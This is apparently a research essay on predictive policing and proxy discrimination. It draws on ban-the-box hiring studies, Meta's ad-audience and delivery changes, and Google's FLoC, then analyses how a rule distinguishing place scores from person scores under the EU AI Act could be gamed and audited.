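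Chicago used person-level and place-level systems at the same time. An evaluation found that the pilot list of likely homicide victims had little success, but police developed it into a much larger set of scores. The Markup cites a Chicago Sun-Times report that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some with no record of violence. Police stopped using the scores in November 2019, according to the city's inspector general, whose office criticised their reliability and the way they counted arrests that had not led to convictions. By then, many districts already had intelligence centres with gunshot sensors and HunchLab's crime maps. Police therefore did not create the centres to replace the scores, although officers may have relied on the centres more after the scores ended.

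Chicago's use of gunshot sensors also provides documented evidence that a place can affect how police treat a person. The sensors detect shots and do not predict crime, but officers learn which areas produce many alerts. In 2021 the inspector general's office found reports in which officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping someone or patting them down. The office did not establish how often this happened, but these officers were using an area's history against individuals, as critics of crime maps fear.

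Dutch police introduced the Crime Anticipation System nationwide from 2017. It divides the map into squares 125 metres across and predicts crimes such as burglary in each one. Its inputs have included past crimes, the distance to the homes of known suspects, and statistics on residents, such as how many receive benefits. *The Politics and Biases of the "Crime Anticipation System" of the Dutch Police* (Oosterloo and van Schie, 2018) describes how an early version also used the number of "non-Western" immigrants in an area, which the police later removed. A prediction about a square can thus depend on where particular suspects live and on the ethnicity of their neighbours.

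Dutch police also used a separate tool to score individuals for their risk of violence, which they dropped in 2022 after questions from the news site Follow the Money. The map had already been in national use for years, so police did not adopt it as a replacement. There is no public evidence that patrols in the marked squares increased when the violence scoring ended.

The same overlap is common in the United Kingdom. Amnesty's 2025 report identifies 33 forces that had used predictive systems, 32 of them for places and 11 for individuals, so at least ten had used both. Amnesty documents this use well, but its argument that the maps cause discriminatory stops is harder to verify, because British stop records include the person's ethnicity and the approximate location but not whether the officer was there because of a forecast.

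London's experience suggests that police can replace a system without changing its unit of analysis. In early 2024, the Metropolitan Police scrapped its Gangs Violence Matrix, a list of suspected gang members, most of them Black. The force introduced a different tool that also ranks individuals by their risk of violence. Similarly, Kent Police stopped paying for PredPol, a place-based system, in 2018 and planned to develop its own system for predicting where crime would occur.

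These cases show that police often keep some place-based targeting when they stop scoring people. In most of them, though, police used the maps before the scores or at the same time. None of the cases has records good enough to show how many stops, if any, moved from people on a list to people in a marked area.

### Drivers selected by their routes

The US Border Patrol has gone further in turning information about places into suspicion of individuals. *Border Patrol is monitoring US drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Associated Press, 2025) reported that the agency collects number-plate readings from cameras around the country, some hidden in roadside equipment. An algorithm flags cars based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then ask local police to stop a flagged car. Officers have cited an ordinary reason for the stop, such as speeding or a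 missed signal, then questioned the driver in detail and searched the car.

The system is person-based even though every input can be a place and a time, because a number plate leads to an identifiable owner. Unlike with a crime map, police can stop one driver while everyone else on the same road drives on. Alek Schott was returning to Houston from a work trip to a Texas town near the border when a sheriff's deputy pulled him over. Officers searched his truck and found nothing illegal, and Schott sued.

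The agency told the Associated Press that it uses the cameras to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that it does so within federal law and constitutional protections. Courts have long let agents near the border consider the area and its usual traffic when deciding whether to stop a car. The Supreme Court listed both factors in *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975) and held that apparent Mexican ancestry could also be relevant but could not justify a stop by itself.

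Agents have been documented using travel patterns to select drivers, some of whom had done nothing illegal. It is not known whether the algorithm disproportionately selects Latino drivers. Routes near the border could easily act as a proxy for ethnicity because many of their regular drivers are Latino. To test this, an auditor would need to know the ethnicity of the drivers the system flagged and of the other drivers on the same roads. Records of the stops alone would not be enough, especially if they list speeding as the reason and omit the Border Patrol's request.

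## What happened when rules removed individual information

Hiring and online advertising offer better evidence than policing of what happens when decision-makers lose information about individuals. American laws removed a question about criminal convictions from job application forms, Meta removed age, gender and postcode from a tool that picks audiences for adverts, and Google tried to sort web users into large groups instead of tracking them individually. Researchers measured some of the results in all three cases.

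The hiring studies examine employers' decisions, not AI systems. Meta uses machine learning to choose who sees an advert, and Google grouped people with a fairly simple clustering algorithm. None of these changes replaced a score for a person with a score for a place, so they are only indirect evidence about police maps. But the hiring laws and Meta's changes test whether decision-makers who know less about individuals treat groups more equally. Google's aim was privacy, the other main argument for scoring groups instead of people.

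### Job applications without the conviction question

Many American employers ask applicants to tick a box if they have been convicted of a crime. "Ban the box" laws make employers wait to ask until later in the hiring process, often after an interview or a conditional job offer. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) counts 37 states and 150 cities and counties with such laws, many of which cover only government jobs.

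Supporters expected the laws to help Black men in particular, because they are more likely to have a criminal record. Some economists expected the opposite because of statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by their group's average when information about that person is missing or hard to get. An employer who wants to avoid people with convictions, and can no longer ask, may guess from an applicant's race. Black applicants with clean records then lose the chance to say so, while white applicants with convictions benefit from the guess. American law forbids this discrimination even when the group average is accurate, but such discrimination is hard to prove.

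Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested the theory by sending employers about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men. The applications were for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City, mostly at restaurant and shop chains, before and after each place's law took effect in 2015. Agan and Starr sent them in pairs, one with a distinctly Black name and the other with a distinctly white name, and randomly chose which applicants had a felony conviction. Some employers had never asked about convictions, so changes in their behaviour showed what would probably have happened without the laws.

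Employers with a criminal-record box on their job applications called back 8.2% of applicants who had a conviction and 13.4% of those without one. White applicants to these employers received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the box was removed, and 43% more afterward. Black applicants without convictions received far fewer callbacks than before, and white applicants with convictions received more, as the theory predicts.

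Employers also seem to have overestimated the difference in conviction rates between Black and white applicants. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction. If an employer had used those figures to weight its old callback rates for applicants with and without convictions, it would have called back about 12.1% of Black applicants and 13.1% of white applicants, a gap of one percentage point. An employer who assumed that every Black applicant had a conviction and no white applicant did would have had a gap of 5.2 points. The actual gap grew by about four points. The national figures may not fit young men who apply for restaurant jobs, but the two groups' conviction rates would have to differ by about 77 points, instead of 19, to justify a change that large.

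The researchers also think employers relied on exaggerated impressions of the difference. In a later paper using the same data, Agan and Starr find that employers in communities with fewer Black residents appear more likely to hold such stereotypes. A year without work or a high-school equivalency certificate in place of a diploma could also have hinted at time in prison, but neither had a significant effect on callbacks when it appeared on an application.

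### The dispute over employment

Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, measured employment rather than callbacks, because a callback may not lead to a job and a rejected applicant may find work elsewhere. They used 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, and focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. For each racial group, they compared the change in employment where a ban-the-box law took effect with the change elsewhere in the same region, after allowing for each city's existing trend.

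Employment of these young Black men fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. It fell by an estimated 2.3 points among Hispanic men, with weaker statistical support, and there was no overall effect on white men. Older Black men without degrees became more likely to work, which suggests that employers were avoiding people they thought had recently left prison, not Black workers in general. Doleac and Hansen found smaller losses for Black men in places where a larger share of residents were Black. Losses were larger when national unemployment was high, when employers have more applicants and can more easily reject a whole group of them.

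The Current Population Survey does not ask about criminal records, so it can't show whether the men who lost work had convictions. The result also depends on which survey is used. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) corrected errors in the list of where and when laws were in force. The estimate from the Current Population Survey hardly changed, but the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, no longer showed a detectable effect. Burton and Wasser found that differences in who was surveyed and how answers were weighted did not explain the gap. The larger survey should have been better able to detect an effect of the size Doleac and Hansen reported.

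Kaestner and Wang extended the analysis to 2019, when many more laws covered private employers. For 2004 to 2014, they found a fall in young Black men's employment much like the original one. For 2014 to 2019, they found a rise of about two points, and over the whole period the effect was not statistically significant. The early fall came mainly from laws that applied only to state government jobs, and Kaestner and Wang think it was too large to be plausible and may be spurious. Doleac and Hansen partly answer this by arguing that public-sector laws can influence private firms. Walmart and Target, for example, dropped the question voluntarily. Still, it would be surprising if laws covering only state jobs reduced employment more than laws covering nearly all jobs.

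The evidence on callbacks is stronger than the evidence on employment, because Agan and Starr assigned names and convictions at random. But it applies only to employers who removed the question about convictions, and many did not. Kaestner and Wang cite a 2016 survey of businesses around Minneapolis and St Paul, in which 21% still asked the question illegally and another 23% had replaced it with a warning about background checks. A law that many employers ignore could leave total employment unchanged even if it increased discrimination at the firms that obeyed. Kaestner and Wang conclude that the laws neither helped nor harmed less-educated men, apart from a 4% fall in employment for young Hispanic men under laws that covered all state and local government jobs.

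It is also unclear how much the laws helped people with convictions. *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* by Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found that people with records were no more likely to pass an employer's final background check after two such policies took effect. They suggest that employers who lose access to criminal history may rely more on other criteria correlated with it. The policies may work better in government hiring. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* describes research by the economist Terry-Ann Craigie, who found that people with convictions gained public-sector jobs and found no sign of racial stereotyping. The centre suggests that public employers may care more about their image.

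Rules about other kinds of information offer some support for the theory. Doleac and Hansen cite one study in which bans on credit checks reduced Black job-seekers' job-finding rate by 7% to 16%, and another in which Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests. In both cases, Black applicants did better when employers had this information about them, though many people had expected the opposite.

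### Meta's audiences without age, gender or postcode

On Facebook, an advertiser could upload a list of customers or employees and ask for a "Lookalike Audience" of similar users. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in 2018 over discrimination in housing adverts. In the March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to change the tool for housing, job and credit adverts. The new version, called Special Ad Audiences, could still use a person's online behaviour, but not their age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school, postcode or stated romantic interest.

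Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether this made audiences less skewed. They used public voter records to build lists with a known makeup, such as 10,000 men, and gave each list to both tools. Adverts aimed at the Lookalike Audience built from a list of men went to men more than 99% of the time, and those aimed at the Special Ad Audience still did so more than 95% of the time. Both tools produced audiences with an average age of about 22 from lists of people aged 18 to 24.

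Facebook did not report the race of the people who saw an advert, so the researchers made large lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina and measured how many of those voters appeared in each new audience.

| List given to the tool | Tool | Share of Black voters included | Share of white voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
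| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this test, removing the demographic fields did not reduce the racial skew. When the researchers repeated it with 20 different lists for each race, the new tool was slightly less skewed than the old one. But because most people in the audiences were not on the North Carolina lists, Sapiezynski and colleagues treat the results on race as suggestive. The results on gender and age are much firmer.

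This is proxy leakage, and it could happen without anyone at Facebook intending it. The tool looked for people who resembled those on the list. If the people on the list were mostly men, the online habits they shared would often be more common among men. The researchers do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement, which restricted the algorithm's inputs but set no standard for which people it selected.

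An employer could easily have discriminated without meaning to. The researchers built a Special Ad Audience from the accounts of Facebook's own employees and advertised a job-search site to it. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the advert, compared with 54% for an audience built from random Americans. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15%.

Facebook could still deliver adverts unevenly when the audience was balanced, because it chooses which members of an audience see each advert, partly by predicting who will respond. Sapiezynski and colleagues aimed several adverts at the audience built from random Americans. Facebook showed the one for supermarket jobs to a group that was 72% women, and the one for jobs in artificial intelligence to a group that was 66% men. A rule that covered only the choice of audience would not have addressed this second source of disparity, much as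 a rule about police maps does not address the discretion police have within each place.

### A target for who sees the adverts

The US government sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that both its audience tool and its delivery of housing adverts discriminated, and settled the case the same day. According to the Justice Department, Meta stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing adverts, paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and built a Variance Reduction System to even out delivery. Meta chose to apply the system to job and credit adverts too.

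The new system compares two sets of shares. One is the racial or gender makeup of the users who could have seen the advert, weighted by how many adverts of any kind each of them had seen in the past 30 days. The other is the makeup of the impressions, meaning the times Meta actually showed this advert. For each group *g*, call these shares *e*(*g*) and *d*(*g*). Then

variance = ½ Σ |*e*(*g*) − *d*(*g*)|

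This variance is calculated in the same way as the dissimilarity index, with demographic groups in place of areas, and is not variance in the usual statistical sense. If Black users make up 42% of the eligible audience but receive 62% of the impressions, and everyone else is white, the variance is 20 percentage points. Meta would have to move a fifth of all impressions from Black users to white users to bring it to zero.

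Meta makes the correction in the automatic auction it holds among the advertisers who want to reach a user, each time that user opens a page with space for an advert. The system raises or lowers an advertiser's bid, whichever it predicts will reduce the variance. The part that adjusts the bids does not receive the user's race or gender, but Meta has to estimate each user's race from their surname and postcode to measure the result. Under the 2022 settlement, Meta therefore uses postcodes to check for discrimination, which the 2019 settlement had tried to prevent by removing postcodes from an algorithm.

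In January 2023 Meta and the government agreed on targets for housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions. The variance had to be 10 points or less for gender in 91.7% of these adverts and for race in 81%.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the first independent test of the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought 36 pairs of identical adverts for things such as hair products, golf and university courses, and labelled one of each pair as a housing advert to switch the system on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was always above 10 points without the system and always below 10 with it, including 15 pairs where it fell below 5. Gender was less of a problem, since the variance was already below 5 points in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

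Outsiders can't see the makeup of the eligible audience, so the researchers estimated it by averaging across the adverts that the system had corrected. Their test therefore shows that the system pushed very different adverts towards the same racial mix, but not that this mix matched the eligible audience. The change is still far larger than any the 2019 settlement achieved by removing fields.

Meta's correction cut the adverts' reach by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product advert, both groups compared saw less of it. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because the gap narrows without either group gaining. A simpler method they tested, which splits an advertiser's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so the loss was avoidable.

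The targets also count impressions rather than people. If Meta showed a housing advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each gender would receive half the impressions. If the audience was meant to be half women, the variance would be zero, although only one woman saw the advert. The targets also give every advert equal weight, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all impressions. If housing adverts follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that it has done so. Counting the people reached in each group would remove both problems.

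The results were much worse for adverts that no court target covered. When the researchers labelled the hair-product advert as housing, about 43% to 44% of the people who saw it were Black, compared with 60% to 65% without the system. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, although Meta says it uses the same framework for all three labels. These results are less certain than the housing results because the tests used only one advert and three audiences.

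The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight of Meta would last until 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but the department has since turned against liability based on outcomes alone, so a new federal case over skewed delivery looks unlikely. If Meta treats housing adverts as it treated job and credit adverts in these tests, much of the old disparity could return.

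### Google's browsing cohorts

Google planned a more literal change from individuals to groups. Advertisers have long tracked people with third-party cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same browser on many different websites. In 2020 Google announced that it would remove these cookies from Chrome and proposed a replacement called Federated Learning of Cohorts, or FLoC. Websites would see the ID number of a user's group, or cohort, but not the user's browsing history.

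In the version that researchers later reconstructed, the browser each week turned the list of websites a person had visited into a short code, and similar lists tended to get similar codes. A central server then sorted the codes into cohorts of at least 2,000 people. In its 2021 trial, Google created 33,872 cohorts and blocked the 2.3% whose members were unusually likely to visit sensitive sites, such as medical or religious ones. It did not report whether any cohorts had unusually high shares of Black or poor people.

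In *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, Berke and Calacci (2022) used a year of browsing records from more than 90,000 American devices to check whether advertising cohorts concentrated people by race or income. They applied Google's own test for sensitive cohorts, counting those in which a racial or income group's share was more than 10 percentage points above its share of the population. They found no more of these cohorts than chance would produce, although browsing habits differed significantly between the groups.

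This surprising result has several possible explanations. The differences in browsing may have been too small to affect the cohorts, or the algorithm may have grouped people by interests unrelated to race. It may also have been bad at grouping people by anything. If so, FLoC would have protected people from racial targeting only because it was useless to advertisers, and a better version might have exposed them. Berke and Calacci had much less data than Google, so they had to use cohorts of about 30 devices. At that size, chance alone commonly moves the Black share by six percentage points in either direction, which could hide a modest skew. The people in the data had also agreed to let a company track them in return for prizes and free software, so they may not have been typical.

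FLoC did much worse at its main purpose of stopping companies from tracking individuals. A cohort number hides a person among at least 2,000 others for one week, but the number can change every week, and a website can record the changes. Berke and Calacci had about 100 cohorts each week, which allows a million different sequences over three weeks and 100 million over four, but they had only 305,312 four-week browsing histories. More than half of the sequences were unique after three weeks and more than 95% after four. A company that saw the same sequence on two websites could therefore be fairly sure that both came from the same device.

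Adding users would have made this worse, because with a fixed minimum cohort size, more users mean more cohorts and so more possible sequences. Larger cohorts would have made people harder to identify but given advertisers less information about them. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) lists other weaknesses that independent researchers found, including attacks in which someone fills a cohort with fake users to isolate a real one. Google cancelled FLoC in early 2022, with little explanation, and proposed a system called Topics to replace it.

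FLoC apparently revealed nothing about race, yet it could identify almost everyone within a month. An auditor would have had to check for both discrimination and tracking to see this, and would have approved FLoC after checking only for discrimination. A police system that reports only group scores could also pass a discrimination check and still expose individuals, if officers or vendors can combine enough scores to single out a person.

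### How the harm returned

In each of these cases, the rule or design removed a piece of information, but someone still had a reason to want it and another way to get it.

| Change | What replaced the missing information | How soon | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws delaying questions about convictions | Employers' guesses based on applicants' names | Within months | Possibly a shortage of applicants, and weak enforcement |
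| Meta's removal of demographic fields | Online behaviour that differs between groups | Already present in tests the same year | For housing adverts, a court-backed target for delivery |
| Google's cohorts | The sequence of a person's cohort numbers | Three to four weeks | Google cancelled the project |

Police officers who lose a list of high-risk people would be in much the same position as the employers. They would still want to know who is dangerous and would still see a person's race before deciding on a stop, so they might rely on exaggerated impressions of group differences, as employers apparently did. But an officer needs a legal reason for a stop and may have to write it down, whereas an employer loses very little by rejecting an applicant. Officers would also be losing only a prediction, not a fact about each person as the employers did, and if the prediction was poor, they would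 have less useful information to replace.

Meta's experience applies more to the software itself. A police force that deletes race and postcode from a model but leaves in arrests and police contacts is repeating the approach of the 2019 settlement. The later target worked better because it measured how Meta treated each group in the end, regardless of which algorithm had caused the disparity. A similar target for police would cover stops and searches.

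Levelling down is a drawback of Meta's system because everyone hears about fewer jobs and flats, but it could be an advantage in policing. If a police force met its target by searching fewer people in the group it had searched too often, without searching more of anyone else, the disparity and the number of people wrongly searched would probably both fall.

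## How a rule about units can be gamed

Meta met its housing target by changing who saw its adverts. A police force or vendor that faces a rule about units may find it easier to change how its system is classified, or how it reports the results, and go on treating people as before. That counts as gaming here, whether or not anyone intends it. The best check is whether police stop, visit or search much the same people after the change as they did before it.

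The rules described so far would let a police force shrink the places it scores until each contains one household, attach place scores to people in a separate step, add a token fact to a profile, or redraw its areas to lower the reported disparity.

### Places as small as a household

Because the European Commission's exemption for crime maps sets no minimum size for a place, a vendor that can't sell scores for people could try selling scores for addresses. In a city with 8,000 residents per square mile, one of PredPol's squares would have about 72 people on average, but a house has only two or three.

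Small units also weaken the arithmetic case for scoring places, which is that a rule applied to a whole area treats neighbours alike. In the four-area city, area 2 has 500 minority and 500 majority residents. Patrolling the whole area produces a citywide gap of 10.4 percentage points. If police scored households instead, and each household belonged to one group, they could pick out only the 500 minority residents, and the gap would be 31.3 points.

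A regulator would check how many residents the smallest unit has, whether boundaries follow property lines, and whether the inputs include suspects' home addresses. A rule that only sets a minimum population per unit is easy to get round. Suppose a force forecasts 3.0 call-outs a month for a block of 100 homes and 3.9 for the same block plus the house next door. The difference gives a forecast of 0.9 for that house. A force could also reach the minimum by joining one house to a tower block that its officers never visit. The rule would have to limit overlapping units, and a regulator would need patrol logs to check whether officers covered the whole unit.

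A minimum number of residents per unit causes problems even when everyone respects it. Calls to the police cluster at a few addresses, but police can't use a map of larger units to send an officer to one troublesome bar or one repeatedly burgled home. Car parks have no residents, so they would need an exemption. And if police want to watch a household of four, a minimum of 100 residents exposes at least 96 neighbours to the same patrols. This protects the household's privacy, but it may increase the number of people wrongly burdened.

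### Joining the score to people later

A system that uses a location's score to profile someone counts as person-based, so a police force might try splitting up the work to avoid the rule. A company would supply the map, a clerk would copy each area's score into the files of people who live there, and a fixed points rule would rank the files. Each part could look lawful by itself, because the map is exempt and the points rule is not an AI system under the Act.

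The effect on individuals can be large. Suppose the points rule gives people 5, 3, 2 or 1 points for living in area 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the four-area city. Minority residents would start with an average of 3.75 points and majority residents with 2.08, before the rule counted anything they had done.

The Commission's guidance partly prevents this. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles from a privacy think tank, points out that the guidance counts misuse as a form of use. The guidance also says that providers should not sell systems that are "reasonably likely" to be used in a banned way. A vendor whose map lets customers look up scores by home address and export them to a database of suspects would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the risk. Hiring a contractor to link the scores to suspects shouldn't avoid the ban either, since the Commission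 extends it to private firms doing police work, partly to prevent circumvention. The guidance offers much less protection when an officer remembers the map and uses it to judge the next person he meets.

Evidence that the map has been joined to records about people would include a shared field, such as an address, that links the two. Access logs might show that officers opened the forecast just before they searched for a name. Officers might also give the forecast as a reason in their stop reports.

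The remedy is a rule on how place scores are used, which would forbid staff from copying them into personal files or citing them as grounds for a stop. A police force could also take forecasts away from officers at the end of a shift, since PredPol's were valid for only twelve hours. It would have to keep a sealed copy for auditors to check.

Without exceptions, such a rule would block some reasonable uses, such as combining area forecasts with evidence against existing suspects. Exceptions need supervision, and logging every officer's use of the map costs money. An American city would also have to set a stricter standard than the Supreme Court's, which lets officers count an area's high crime rate as part of their reason for a stop.

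### A token fact

A vendor might add one fact about a person's conduct and argue that its crime predictions no longer rest "solely" on profiling. The Commission requires any such addition to be "real, substantial and meaningful" but sets no numerical threshold, so a regulator would have to devise a test for this.

One way to test whether a fact affects the results is to remove it and run the system again. Suppose a police force scores 10,000 residents by age, address and debts, adds one point for anyone who has ever been near a reported burglary, and flags the 200 with the highest scores. If 197 of those 200 are still flagged without that point, the burglary fact is a token addition.

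A fact can strongly influence a person's score and still be weak evidence of crime. If a police force scores only people with an entry in its database, dropping that condition could change most of the list. Yet an entry may record only that an officer once questioned someone on a heavily patrolled street. If a place-based system directed those patrols, it would be producing the facts that made a person-based system look lawful. So the regulator also has to ask whether the fact concerns a crime, and whether the police knew it before the software produced the score. The Commission's reference to "pre-established objective and verifiable facts" supports both questions. In an example about tax fraud, the Commission describes information inferred by software as non-objective and hard to verify, so a label such as "probable gang associate" probably wouldn't count as such a fact.

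Human review can also be a token gesture if the officer approves every score. The Future of Privacy Forum's article on crime prediction cites the Dutch data protection authority's view that human intervention must contribute meaningfully to a decision and can't be just symbolic. A regulator could count how often reviewers overrule the software, although a low count might only mean that the software is accurate. It would learn more by inserting some wrong scores and checking whether reviewers caught them.

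Under this flexible standard, a force with thin but genuine evidence can't be sure in advance that the evidence will be enough. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that both vendors and users will have to document how they reached their decisions. A numerical threshold would be easier to apply, but if the extra facts had to change at least a quarter of the flags, vendors would design systems that changed exactly a quarter.

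### Redrawing the areas

The last move is to change the statistics without changing the system. In the four-area city, the dissimilarity index is 52.1 points. Suppose the city merges area 1 with area 4 and area 2 with area 3. The new areas have 56.3% and 43.8% of the minority, and 45.8% and 54.2% of the majority, so the index falls to 10.4 points and the city looks far less segregated, although nobody has moved house.

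If police keep patrolling only the streets of old area 1, they still cover 50% of the minority and 8.3% of the majority, a true gap of 41.7 points. A report based on the merged areas would show patrols covering half the residents of one merged area. Anyone who assumed that the patrolled half had the same makeup as the whole area would calculate that 28.1% of the minority and 22.9% of the majority were exposed. The reported gap would be 5.2 points, an eighth of the true one.

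| Areas merged | Dissimilarity index | Reported gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 points | 41.7 points | 41.7 points |
| 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | 52.1 points | 26.0 points | 41.7 points |
| 1 with 3, and 2 with 4 | 20.8 points | 10.4 points | 41.7 points |
| 1 with 4, and 2 with 3 | 10.4 points | 5.2 points | 41.7 points |

This is the modifiable areal unit problem, which geographers identified in 1934 and named in 1979, according to Saxena and colleagues. They distinguish a scale effect from a zonal effect, and the table contains both. Going from four areas to two changes the scale, and choosing which areas to pair changes the zones. Four areas can be paired in only three ways, but 20 can be paired in more than 650 million. Most of these pairings would join areas that don't touch, but a computer could still search the rest for the most flattering map.

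The same merger would be a real improvement if police had to patrol each new area evenly. Patrols across all of areas 1 and 4 would cover 56.3% of the minority and 45.8% of the majority, so the actual gap would be 10.4 points. *Individual and group fairness in geographical partitioning* (2025) develops a method of drawing districts in which each group has the same share as in the whole population, even in segregated regions. Its motivating case is schools, where some writers have recommended "reverse gerrymandering" to achieve integration. Moving a school boundary changes which children learn together, but moving a boundary in a police report has no effect unless the patrols move too, so a regulator should ask for the patrol logs from before and after the change.

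### Models that look fair on chosen boundaries

Where boundaries are drawn can also change whether a model appears to work equally well in different places. In *Fairness by “Where”*, Xie, He and colleagues (2022) describe a model whose predictions are all correct in the left half of a map and all wrong in the right half. An auditor who compares left with right finds accuracy of 100% and 0%, but one who compares top with bottom finds 50% in each half and concludes that the model is fair.

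They then tested a model that identifies crops in satellite images of about 6,700 square kilometres of California's Central Valley. They divided the region in 24 ways, using grids of up to five rows and five columns, and measured how unevenly the model performed across the areas of each grid. Retraining the model to perform evenly across four vertical strips reduced the total unevenness over all 24 grids by less than 2%. Retraining it on grids picked at random from the 24 reduced it by 21%, with no loss of overall accuracy. Those figures give common crops more weight. When every crop counted equally, the reductions were 31% for the strips and 39% for the random grids. Making a model fairer across one set of boundaries therefore sometimes makes it fairer across others, but an auditor can't rely on this.

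He, Xie and colleagues, in *Sailing in the Location-Based Fairness-Bias Sphere*, went further and built models designed to look fair on some chosen grids while performing unevenly on a hidden one. For each area, their method determines whether better or worse performance would serve each aim, then trains the model only on areas where the two aims agree. If overall accuracy drifts too far, a round of ordinary training restores it. On the chosen grids, the resulting models looked about as fair as models trained only for fairness, but on the hidden grid they performed less evenly than those models did. In a separate test on Indonesian satellite data, the researchers made a model label much of one palm-oil area as forest while its accuracy over the whole region stayed similar.

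Each extra grid on which a model had to look fair made it harder to hide unfairness elsewhere. With two or more such grids, the hidden grid was sometimes more even than in the original model, which nobody had tried to make fair.

Both studies measured whether a model was equally accurate in different areas. Neither concerned people, and equal accuracy across areas is quite different from whether police stop one group more than another. But the deceptive method doesn't depend on crops, so a vendor that knew which police districts an auditor would use might be able to train a crime forecast the same way.

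### Fair to each group, unfair to combinations

A rule that checks group categories one at a time can also be gamed. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical population divided equally into Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A model flags every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. It flags half of each race and half of each sex, so it passes separate checks on race and sex even though it flags all Black men and no Black women.

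The same can happen with race and place. Suppose districts A and B each have 100 Black and 100 white residents. Police stop 20 Black residents and no white residents in A, and 20 white residents and no Black residents in B. The stop rate is 10% for each race and each district, so the individual disparity across the city is zero. A regulator that checked only the citywide figure would miss that police stopped one in five Black residents of A and none of their white neighbours.

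Similar violations can arise without any intent to deceive. Kearns and colleagues found them when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common techniques for making models fair often satisfied the test for single groups but failed it substantially for combinations of groups.

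The remedy is to check combinations of protected characteristics, but 18 characteristics, each either counted or ignored, produce 262,144 possible groups. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching such a collection is computationally hard in the worst case, so an auditor shouldn't expect a fast method that always finds the problem. In practice, ordinary learning algorithms search fairly well. The researchers used one algorithm to find the group with the largest disparity and another to adjust the model in response, and repeated this until neither could improve much. They tested the method on the Communities and Crime dataset, in which each record describes an American community rather than a person.

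No model can be fair to every possible group, since the people it gets wrong are also a group. A regulator therefore has to specify which combinations of traits count, and figures for small groups are unreliable. Ten districts, four ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 320 groups. If a police force makes 10,000 stops a year, each group averages about 31 stops.

### Fixing the boundaries in advance

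A city can prevent convenient redrawing of its reporting areas by publishing them before a system starts and keeping them for several years. Fixed areas also let residents follow what police do there from year to year. Saxena and colleagues argue that clear school-district lines let a low-income family decide whether to make sacrifices to live in a better district, while fuzzy lines mainly hurt families who can't afford to live clearly inside the better district.

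Fixed areas go out of date as people move and neighbourhoods gentrify. A vendor also knows exactly which test it has to pass, and the crop experiments show how a model could exploit that. *B-Fair* (2026) similarly concludes that a verdict of fairness based on a single set of boundaries is fragile. Publishing one set of areas while the auditor keeps others secret would deal with both problems, but it would cause some argument when the results disagree. Auditors can also scan many boundaries at once, though Lettich warns that someone could still game one such method by merging badly treated areas with fairly treated neighbours.

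Where a force records the ethnicity of each person it stops, a simpler defence is to measure the citywide gap in stops between ethnic groups by counting people. Merging areas cannot change that gap. Area figures are then needed only to show where the gap arises, so a force has much less to gain from redrawing the areas.

### Demonstrated and possible manipulation

Researchers have shown that a model can look fair under one set of boundaries and be biased under another. No police force or vendor is publicly known to have used any of the four moves to get round a rule about units. The closest real practices had other purposes. Kent's analyst marked squares because prolific offenders lived in them, Durham's tool used a postcode to help score a person, and officers in Chicago cited an area's gunshot alerts when they stopped individuals. These cases show that police can use ordinary tools to score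 an offender's home as a place, or to treat a place's history as grounds for suspecting a person.

There is also no known enforcement case over the AI Act's ban on predicting a person's crimes. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced action over any of the Act's banned practices. In September, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026) reported that the Danish digital agency had completed its first inspections for banned practices, in industries including telemarketing.

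The lack of cases is weak evidence that everyone is complying, because many authorities have barely started work. In March, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, the Commission's list covered only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Responsibility is also divided among regulators. Ireland's draft law, for example, splits enforcement of the bans among several bodies, including its central bank, workplace relations body, media regulator and data protection authority.

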